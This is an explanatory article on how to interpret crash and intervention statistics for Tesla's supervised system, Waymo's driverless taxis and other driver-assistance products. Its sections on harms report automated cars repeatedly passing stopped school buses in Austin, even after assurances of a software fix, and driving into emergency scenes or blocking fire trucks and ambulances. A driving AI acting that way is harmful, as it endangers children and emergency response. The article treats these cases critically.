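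A single trip contains many such encounters. At a 99% pass rate, the chance of getting through 20 of them without a failure is 0.99^20, or 82%, and for 100 it is 37%. Traffic lights had a pass rate of 97.5%, so a commuter who passes ten on the way to work would have a 22% chance of having to intervene at least once. These figures assume that failures are independent. In practice they may cluster at particular junctions, in which case some commuters would have no trouble and others would have it every morning.

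Tesla's results add up to 2,267 failures over the 611 runs it lists, or about 3.7 per run and roughly one every 10 km. A single intervention may count as several failures if a junction also has a light and a crossing, so the number of interventions was probably lower. But Tesla did not count interventions outside the predefined tests.

The average also hides weak points. The system passed 99.96% of the tests at bus stops but only about 93% of the tests for stop signs and for keeping out of bus lanes. One set of daytime results includes 26 failures at 113 motorway exits.

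Tesla chose difficult routes and says it did not train the system on them, so the results are more informative than the same number of easy miles. But it repeated each route between 32 and 184 times, so the 230,000 tests cover only about 2,000 different places. The tests had no safety-critical events, but a trained driver intervened more than once on a typical run, and the filing does not show what would have happened without those interventions.

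### Reviewers' videos and single test drives

A system that needs an intervention every 10 miles on average can still complete a 30-mile drive without one. A buyer can use such a drive to judge things that happen on every trip, such as how smoothly the car brakes, how long it hesitates at junctions and how clearly it gives warnings. The drive is too short to reveal anything useful about crashes, which happen to human drivers in the IIHS cities about once every 250,000 miles.

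Videos can also mislead because reviewers choose which drives to publish. Suppose a system needs an intervention every 30 miles on average. It has a 37% chance of completing any one 30-mile drive without help, but a reviewer who makes ten attempts has a 99% chance of recording at least one such drive. A video is better evidence if it is uncut and includes the software version, the country and the number of attempts.

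A video of a failure is stronger evidence than a video of a success. If a video clearly shows a car running a red light with the system on and nobody touching the controls, that version of the system can run a red light, however many good drives it has completed. One video cannot show how often this happens.

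## How to read crash rates of driverless cars

A driverless taxi has no safety driver to correct its mistakes, so its crashes are direct evidence of how the whole system performs in traffic. Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for a useful comparison with human drivers. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, but companies and the police record crashes so differently that most of the work is making the counts comparable.

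### Six steps

1. **Define the crash.** Any contact, a crash worth reporting to the police and a crash with an injury give very different totals.
2. **Count it the same way on both sides.** Police files leave out most scraped bumpers, so the driverless count should too.
3. **Match the roads and places.** Cars that never use freeways need a human comparison without freeways.
4. **Divide by exposure**, normally miles.
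5. **Give an interval**, because a small number of crashes can be high or low by chance.
6. **Ask who is missing.** Some companies publish no mileage, and many human crashes never reach the police.

A company's crash rate counts its own vehicles, so the right comparison is the national rate of crashed vehicles. Waymo points out that the United States had 5.93 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.53 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a company's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes its fleet look almost 80% worse than it is.

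Researchers have collected such rules in the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), published in 2025. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names reconciling differences in crash reporting as one of the checklist's key recommendations. The checklist also recommends using crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. The same gain of 250,000 miles between crashes cuts crashes by half when the starting point is 250,000 miles, but by only 25% when it is 750,000. Fifteen people wrote the checklist, including researchers from both IIHS and Waymo, so some of the people who calculate these rates also helped write the rules for judging them.

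### The Standing General Order

The main national source of crash data is the reports that companies must file under an order NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires the companies it names to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or Level 2 system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The reporting rules for Level 2 systems are narrower.

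The 30-second rule prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched off just before impact. But a car at 30 mph covers about 400 metres in 30 seconds, so the reports also include crashes in which a person had taken over well before impact. A report under the order therefore does not prove that the system was driving when the car crashed.

For automated driving systems, the current rules are:

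- **Within five days:** crashes with a death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck.
- **Monthly:** other crashes in which the company expects the property damage to exceed $1,000.
- **Monthly, even below $1,000:** crashes in which the automated car was the only vehicle or struck another vehicle or object.

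The $1,000 threshold took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had to report property damage of any amount, so a fall in reports after that date may be due to the threshold rather than better driving.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the agency has not adjusted its crash counts for how many cars a company runs or how far they drive. The order does not require companies to report either number. A company with 100 crashes in 100 million miles has one-fifth the crash rate of a company with 10 crashes in 2 million miles, but its total is ten times as high.

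### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

In July 2026 IIHS published a study by Teoh and colleagues that compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The researchers first had to narrow the federal reports to crashes that resemble those in police files.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports from companies | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates and updates | 977 |
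| Crashes on public roads with the automated system driving | 736 |
| Crashes that people would, or might, report to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo cars | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo cars in driverless operation | 64 |

Many duplicates arose because two companies had to report the same crash, as General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise did. The next stage removed 239 incidents, such as those where a person was driving the car or the car hit small debris. Two more reports had too little text to judge.

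The researchers then read the narrative, the company's short description, of every remaining crash. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Leaving out the sensors matters because a light knock can break a lidar unit that costs far more than a bumper. The researchers always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed. A complaint of pain usually wasn't enough if the person then left the scene.

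Two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed any case where no two agreed. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups, which together made up 22% of the 736 crashes. Including the "maybe" cases makes Waymo's record look worse, because only 25 of its 64 driverless crashes were a clear "yes".

Towing is a poor test of a crash's severity because companies often tow an automated car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes in the federal data in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which only the other vehicle was.

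### The rate and its interval

The crash rates for human drivers come from police reports in Arizona, California and Texas, and from official estimates of traffic in the same urban areas. Teoh and colleagues removed interstates and freeways from both because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study.

Waymo: 64 crashes / 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 crashes / 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

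Rate ratio: 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32

Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. Human drivers at their average rate would have had about 203 crashes over Waymo's distance.

The crash rate for the same cars over the same miles depends on what counts as a crash. Before the researchers judged severity, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles. Dividing that rate by the human rate would suggest that the cars crash 83% more often than people do.

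An approximate 95% interval around a ratio runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96/√n) to the ratio multiplied by it, where n is the smaller group's number of crashes. With 64 crashes, this factor is 1.28 (coincidentally the same number as Waymo's crash rate), so the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40. The human crash count is so large that it adds almost no uncertainty.

The interval allows for chance but not for mistakes in judging the narratives. Waymo would match the human rate only if the researchers had misjudged 139 of its 308 driverless crashes coded "no", which is not plausible. A more realistic check uses federal records, where the researchers found police involvement in 16% of all "no" cases. Adding 16% of Waymo's 308 to its count gives about 113 crashes, a rate still 44% below the human one.

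Jang used a language model to classify the same kind of narratives by a written rule. Among crashes selected like those in the IIHS study, the model classified 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in that study. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 61% instead of 68%. How the narratives are judged affects the size of the reduction, but not whether there is one.

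Combining cities can also mislead, because most of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while Los Angeles had a large share of the human-driven miles. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles there gives about 192 expected crashes and a reduction of 67%, so the different mix hardly matters here.

The results for separate kinds of crash are less certain:

- **Injury crashes:** 14, or 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49 for human drivers, which is 81% lower. The interval for the ratio is 0.11 to 0.32.
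- **Waymo hits the car in front:** 2 crashes, 91% lower.
- **Another car hits Waymo from behind:** 13 crashes, 40% lower. The interval runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so there may be no difference.
- **Crashes with cyclists:** 3, or 19% higher. The interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data cannot show whether Waymo is better or worse.

### Two crashes in Austin

The study's results by city show how uncertain a crash rate is when it is based on few crashes. The table gives rates per million miles with exact 95% Poisson intervals, which suit small counts better than the approximation above.

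| City | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Waymo rate | Interval | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 1.0 to 2.3 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 0.4 to 2.5 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 0.4 to 13 | 3.48 |

Waymo's recorded crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers in Austin, but it is based on only two crashes in 0.555 million miles. One crash fewer would have halved the rate to 1.8 per million miles, and one more would have raised it to 5.4. A count of two is compatible with a long-term average of anything from 0.24 to 7.2 crashes over that distance. This is equivalent to roughly 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, a range that includes both excellent and terrible records.

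If a city has no crashes, the rule of three gives the upper limit on the crash rate. An interval like those in the table works for one or more crashes.

### Waymo's own figures

On 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) released figures covering about 271 million driverless miles through June, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. They cover driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but not on freeways. The rates are per million miles.

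| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo has now driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports an injury crash rate there 84% below the benchmark. In an earlier release, at about 170 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 82%, 83% and 92% for the same three outcomes, so the results have been stable as the fleet has grown.

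The serious-injury figure still depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the uncertainty interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it must file under the federal order, and the researchers behind its method have published it in peer-reviewed papers. The benchmark starts with police reports of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo then makes two adjustments:

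1. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Dense districts usually have more crashes per mile, so this tends to raise the human rate.
2. For injury crashes, it allows for the 32% that people do not report to the police, according to an NHTSA estimate. This multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or 1.47.

These choices greatly affect the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS calculated 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drive mainly in the dense city.

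Waymo's benchmark fits its routes better but relies on more modelling. The IIHS benchmark is simpler but probably makes human drivers in San Francisco look safer than they are. Even so, Waymo's injury crash rate there is 76% lower than the human rate by the IIHS benchmark, and 90% lower by Waymo's own. The rate is far lower by both methods, which is more convincing than either percentage alone.

### Objections and replies

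Driverless cars often travel without passengers, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with occupied cars. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone.

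This is a good reason not to attribute the whole 81% reduction in injury crashes to better driving. But if the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' crashes did, about 29 of the 64 crashes would have involved a known or possible injury. That is 0.58 per million miles, still about 60% below the human rate. Waymo also replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed show a similar reduction. The overall crash rate doesn't depend on whether the cars carry passengers.

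Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower impacts injure fewer people. Nobody has published the mileage needed to compare crash rates at each speed limit. Waymo's weighting by area partly corrects for this, but it doesn't adjust for speed limits directly.

Other differences may favour human drivers. Waymo had 41% of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which may mean Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are generally higher. Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for time of day.

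The average human crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars, so a system that beats it may still drive worse than a careful person. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a system "safe". The average is the right comparison for estimating what would happen if driverless cars replaced ordinary traffic. But a parent choosing between a robotaxi and driving sober in a new car needs a stricter comparison, with sober drivers in new cars.

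*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. One of its benchmarks was recent cars with modern driver assistance, and Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those cars. This comparison accounts for the age of the car, but drivers of new cars can still be drunk or distracted.

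**Unreported human crashes.** If people don't report all their crashes to the police but companies report all of theirs, the comparison is unfair to the companies. Correcting for this requires an estimate, but most of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes remains without it. Without the 32% correction, the human benchmark for Waymo's injury crashes falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. IIHS avoids the correction by instead removing from Waymo's count the crashes that a person would probably not have reported.

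**Company data.** Waymo supplies the crash reports, the narratives and the mileage. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false crash reports. The narratives are weaker evidence. Jang found that the narratives left out 18% of recorded airbag deployments, although IIHS took airbag deployments from a separate field on the form. The companies' wording also affects who seems to have hit whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model used to read the narratives gave the same result for only 7.

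Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. If it overstated its miles by 10%, the correct ratio would be only slightly higher, at 0.35 instead of 0.32. It would have to overstate them more than threefold to hide a crash rate as high as the human one. Mileage reports that were required and independently checked would still be better.

The federal data for 2021 to 2024 contain no fatal crashes of automated cars, but this is weak evidence that they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles and have a 33% chance of none.

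At the same rate, about six would occur in 271 million miles. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its "serious injury or death" category doesn't show how it compares on deaths alone, because serious injuries far outnumber deaths and so determine the result. Waymo also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its system avoided most of the collisions, but these have the same weaknesses as other simulated tests.

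Cheap robotaxis could increase traffic by adding trips, and empty cars add miles between trips. But if the crash rate falls by 80%, each human mile would have to be replaced by more than five driverless miles before the total number of crashes rose. With the overall IIHS ratio of 0.32, the figure is about three. Waymo understates its case when it says that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel an 80% reduction in crashes.

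### Harms that crash rates miss

The federal order defines a crash as a physical impact, so the rates above exclude cases where a driverless car blocks an ambulance without touching it, even if a patient dies as a result.

In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told developers in a letter that the agency had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The letter did not name companies or give a number of incidents, so it does not show how common the problem is.

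In late May, a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building, according to local media cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

Illegal passing of school buses is a better-documented example. When a bus stops with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, drivers on most roads must stop so children can cross. In a letter in an NHTSA investigation file, the Austin school district reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in autumn 2025, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

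Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. On 12 January 2026, after the remote assistant's wrong answer, an empty Waymo passed another school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop and that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Those drivers' behaviour does not excuse a fault that a company has said it fixed. A fair comparison with human drivers would need the number of stopped buses each group met and how often each failed to stop.

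Another case followed in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk 1370. On 9 November NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is some evidence of improvement, though the period includes the summer holidays and the police do not see every violation.

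None of these school-bus cases caused a crash, so Waymo could have broken this law every week without changing its crash rate. Readers also can't learn much from the rate about how a car behaved before a crash. On 23 January a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road near her school from behind a double-parked SUV. Her injuries were minor, so this appears in the statistics as one minor-injury crash. It would be more useful to know whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly there. The NTSB is investigating.

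### Other companies and other cities

The IIHS result applies to Waymo's cars in the places and years studied. Teoh and colleagues also found 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes in driverless operation by Cruise, which stopped driving without human drivers in October 2023. They could not calculate a crash rate because they did not have Cruise's mileage. The 41 crashes would amount to twice the human rate if the cars had driven 5 million miles, but half the human rate if they had driven 20 million.

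Researchers can also mistake Waymo's record for the whole industry's if they count only the crashes in the federal data that list the driver as "none". Jang found that 455 of the 456 such crashes from 2021 to 2024 were Waymo's, because Cruise filed its driverless crashes under "remote".

Even without mileage data, researchers can compare the kinds of crashes companies have. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind. Without Waymo, the figure was 14, with an interval from 0 to 45. This suggests that other companies' cars also hit the vehicle ahead less often than they are hit from behind. It doesn't show how often they crash, because a company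 with many crashes of every kind could have the same mix.

Both the driverless crash rate and the human benchmark change from city to city. Waymo's injury crash rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five cities, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The advertised reduction therefore depends heavily on how often local human drivers crash. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the figures exclude freeways, where Waymo's problems with construction zones led to its November pause.

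The software and hardware change as well. The IIHS data end in 2024, before the sixth-generation system began driving without a human, and Waymo's totals combine all its versions. Separate results for each version would be more informative, but each would cover fewer miles and have a wider interval.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its mileage each month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. They also want one clearly marked report per crash and standard descriptions of damage, because reading every narrative by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

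## How to read crash rates of cars with a supervising driver

The crash rate of a supervised car measures the system and the driver together, and only on the roads and at the times when the driver chose to switch the system on. It does not show whether the system or the driver prevented a crash. A low rate may come from good software, an attentive driver, easy roads or a modern car.

The relevant mileage is also harder to establish. A robotaxi company can count every mile its cars drive by themselves. For a supervised system, only the miles driven with the system on matter, and usually only the manufacturer knows how many there were. Outside researchers therefore compare cars that have the system with similar cars that lack it, without knowing how often drivers used it.

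### Nissan and BMW cars with and without the system

The best-controlled studies of ordinary products come from IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). Both studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. Some had only emergency features, some also had adaptive cruise control, and some had a Level 2 system that steers as well. The Level 2 system was ProPILOT Assist in the Nissans and Driving Assistant Plus in the BMWs.

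HLDI examined insurance claims in 2021 and found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had fewer claims for damage to other people's property, 8% fewer for Nissan Rogues and 13% fewer for BMWs and Minis (IIHS, 2024). Adding the two Level 2 systems did not significantly reduce claims further. But the claims include many low-speed collisions that a motorway system could not prevent, and HLDI did not know which roads the crashes happened on.

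Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for a benefit that might not have shown up in the claims. She used police reports from 17 US states and counted only the crashes on motorways and similar roads that a Level 2 system might prevent, which were those where the study car ran into the vehicle in front or drifted out of its lane. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

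Rogues with the warning and automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often than Rogues with neither (the interval for the ratio was 0.36 to 0.71). US studies covering several carmakers found almost the same effect. The same feature cut Rogue property claims by only 8%, so a real effect can look much smaller in a broad count.

At first, ProPILOT Assist seemed to add to this. The table compares Rogues that had it with Rogues that had only the matching emergency feature. A ratio below 1 means fewer crashes.

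| Crash type | Motorways and similar roads | Other roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue hits the vehicle in front | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Rogue drifts out of its lane | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |

The right-hand column gives reason to doubt that the system caused the difference. Drivers seldom use ProPILOT Assist on slow local roads, and below 37 mph its lane centering works only behind another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, the difference should be much larger on motorways than on local roads. It was at least as large on local roads, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of it.

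Better headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better of two headlight types, and the gap in lane departures was widest in the dark. Cicchino could account for special headlights in the BMWs, and in those cars adding the Level 2 system to lane departure prevention made no significant difference (0.89, interval 0.68 to 1.17).

Another check is how much people use such systems. Cicchino cites a study of General Motors' Super Cruise in which drivers who used it had it on for 40% of their miles on suitable roads. If Rogue owners did the same, and crashes were spread evenly over those miles, ProPILOT Assist would have to prevent 65% of the remaining rear-end crashes while it was on to produce a 26% reduction overall. In a trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, average use was between 8% and 20%, which is too low for even a perfect system to produce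 a 26% reduction.

The study does not prove that the systems have no benefit. Cicchino had only total mileage, not mileage by road type. If people who buy ProPILOT Assist drive more on motorways, her method would make the system look worse on motorways and better on local roads than it is. The systems were also early designs.

Two other studies in her review support the same conclusion. Leslie and colleagues found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise. Goodall adjusted Tesla's Autopilot figures for the share of driving done on freeways, which narrowed the gap in crash rates between driving with and without Autopilot. Newer systems may do better, but Mueller's overview still reports no added benefit. IIHS president David Harkey calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

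Highway driver assistance could prevent only a small share of crashes. In 2021, 6% of US police-reported crashes were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstate highways. A system that drivers used for half of their interstate miles could prevent at most 3% of all police-reported crashes, and emergency features already prevent some of those. City-driving systems could in principle prevent many more kinds of crash, so Tesla's claims of much larger reductions need a separate test.

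### How Tesla arrives at "seven times safer"

In November 2025 Tesla claimed in a safety report that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) had "7x fewer major collisions", according to Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*. Tesla's finance chief reportedly said "10x safer", and chief executive Elon Musk showed a chart with "85% less crashes", a factor of 6.7. A year later the company was advertising a factor of nine, writes Motorhead (2026) in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla.

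For its May investigation, Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method. Ten said the statistics amounted to misleading marketing. In June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised the findings in a letter to NHTSA, which Markey's office published. The criticism concerns four choices in Tesla's method.

Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed and compared them with national crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. If, for example, two cars were towed for every one whose airbag deployed, this method would make any group of drivers look twice as safe as it is. The federal data have a separate category for airbag deployments, so Tesla could have avoided the mismatch. The senators suspect that Tesla chose the more favorable comparison on purpose, but the choice alone does not prove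 that.

**Crash rate comparisons can set new cars against an old fleet.** Vehicles on North American roads are 12.6 years old on average, according to Tesla's filing for European approval. Many of them lack automatic emergency braking, so comparing Full Self-Driving with them credits the system with benefits that every recent car may have.

The filing shows how large this effect can be, because it includes old and new Teslas that people drove by hand. From January to October 2025, early cars without active safety features had 189 major collisions in 161 million miles, or 1.18 per million miles. Cars with those features had 0.51 per million miles. The early cars' rate was 2.3 times as high, although nobody in either group was using Full Self-Driving. Part of the gap may come from differences between the owners rather than the cars.

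Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If the system puts the car in a bad position and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

A 30-second window also has weaknesses, but Tesla could easily publish both counts. The difference between them would show how many crashes follow a takeover.

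Tesla's count can miss crashes that destroy the car's data connection. National statistics are based on police reports, which don't depend on that connection, so comparing Tesla's count with them favours Tesla. Comparing one group of Teslas with another is less biased, because the same fault can hide crashes in both groups.

Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* says the investigation showed a threefold exaggeration, which would reduce "seven times" to about 2.3 times.

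In April a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish officials slides with the sevenfold claim and an estimate that the system could have saved 32,000 lives, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*. The researchers objected that the estimate depends on replacing every US vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles, with a Tesla at least seven times as safe. The Dutch authority, RDW, said it does not rely on marketing claims.

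### Tesla's better comparison

The European filing also compares Full Self-Driving with people driving Teslas that have active safety features. This comparison removes most of the mismatch in age and uses one definition of a crash for both groups. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or similar restraint. RDW took part in a months-long audit that checked the data for duplicate crashes and checked whether Tesla had assigned each crash to the right group.

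The table shows major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025. Arterials are main through roads, collectors are the busier roads within towns, and local roads mostly serve homes and other destinations.

| Road | Share of system miles | Share of manual miles | System rate | Manual rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 |
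| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 |
| Local | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 |

Cars had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles driven with the system and 12,668 in 24.99 billion miles driven manually. On every type of road, the collision rate was 40% to 69% lower with the system. None of the four intervals for the ratio of the two rates includes 1, which would mean equal rates, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

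This is much stronger evidence than the sevenfold claim, but it supports a much smaller number. It is also more favourable to Tesla's system than the Nissan and BMW results are to theirs, although those studies covered all of a car's miles, not just those driven with the system on.

Tesla's near-miss figures look even better, with automatic emergency braking activating 74% to 84% less often when the system was on. But a drop in near misses does not mean an equal drop in crashes, so crash figures are the better guide when both are available.

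### What road mix does to an overall rate

Dividing all collisions by all miles gives 0.20 collisions per million miles with the system and 0.51 with manual driving, a ratio of 0.39. Part of this gap exists because drivers use the system more on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile with or without it.

To remove that part, apply the manual rates to the system's miles:

- highway: 1,206 million miles × 0.213 = 257 expected collisions
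- arterial: 201 × 0.459 = 92
- urban collector: 423 × 0.760 = 321
- local: 82 × 0.999 = 82

The total is about 752 expected collisions, or 0.39 per million miles. The manual drivers' overall rate would fall from 0.51 to 0.39 if they drove on the system's mix of roads, without driving any better. The system had 382 collisions, so the ratio of actual to expected collisions is 0.51, with an interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.56.

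The choice of comparison changes the result more than anything about the software does. All four figures below use the same 382 collisions.

| Compared with manual driving in | All roads together | Same mix of roads |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas without active safety features | 5.9 times fewer | 4.8 times fewer |
| Teslas with active safety features | 2.5 times fewer | 2.0 times fewer |

The bottom right figure is the fairest of the four. By that figure, the system would be no better than manual driving only if the five-second window left out about 370 major collisions, nearly as many as Tesla counted. That seems unlikely, but leaving out fewer could still noticeably reduce the system's advantage.

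### Drivers choose when to use the system

Even on one type of road, drivers do not switch the system on at random. Tesla cannot currently separate its fleet data by traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it warns that the results are not causal estimates.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 80% of manual miles are easy, with 0.3 collisions per million miles, and 20% are hard (in a snowstorm, say, or at a crowded junction at night), with 1.5 collisions per million miles. The overall manual rate is 0.54. Now suppose the system drives exactly as well as people do, but 95% of the miles drivers use it for are easy and 5% are hard. Its rate is 0.36, which makes it look a third safer than manual driving even though it prevents no collisions.

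If drivers never used the system for hard miles, the ratio would fall to 0.56, close to the 0.51 in Tesla's data. Drivers' choice of when to use the system could therefore account for most of its apparent benefit in this example. In real driving, the miles with and without the system may differ less, and drivers' choices can also make the system look worse than it is.

The cars and drivers in the two groups may also differ. Tesla limits the system's figures to cars with Hardware 4, its newer computer, but describes no such limit for the manual group, so that group may include older cars. Owners who use Full Self-Driving may be more careful than other Tesla owners, or less careful. Comparing the same owners in the same cars, with the system on and off, would remove both differences, but owners would still choose when to use the system.

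### Twelve collisions against 627 in Europe

On 1 September 2026 Tesla released collision figures for the five European countries where drivers could then use its supervised self-driving system. Between April and August, cars using the system had 3 collisions on highways and 9 on other roads, while manually driven Teslas had 137 and 490, according to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*.

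The totals, 12 and 627, differ by a factor of 52, but people drove much further by hand. Tesla itself claimed 4.1 times fewer collisions. If that figure compares collisions per distance driven, the cars driven by hand must have covered almost 13 times the distance.

A count of 12 is small. Its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 21, so the data are compatible with anything from 2.3 to 7.9 times fewer collisions. Tesla's figure was 5.2 in late July, and a few crashes are enough to explain the change since then.

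Road mix also affects this comparison. By July, 64% of the system's distance in these countries was on highways, according to figures in IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. In 2025, European owners who drove their Teslas manually with active safety features covered 45% of their distance on highways. If both shares also held for the September figures, comparing driving on the same mix of roads would reduce 4.1 to about 3.4, with an interval from 1.9 to 6.5.

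The result is still encouraging. But the drivers had had the feature for five months at most, and some for only a few weeks, so we can't tell from the figures whether they will watch less carefully once the system has become routine. The figures also predate Tesla's autumn changes to the European software.

Tesla published its filing on the same day and described it as key evidence behind the Dutch approval. This was an improvement because outsiders can now repeat calculations like those above, but they still cannot check the individual crashes. In June, a spokesperson for ETSC, the road safety group, had suggested that Tesla give the data to a university for independent verification.

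### Fatal crashes and redacted reports

Tesla reported 236 US crashes with driver assistance on for July 2026, its highest monthly total, up from 135 in March. Four of the July crashes were fatal, killing seven people. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) matched the federal reports to local accounts of the crashes. In Upper Marlboro, Maryland, police said a Tesla turning left failed to give way to an oncoming motorcycle. Both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the Tesla died.

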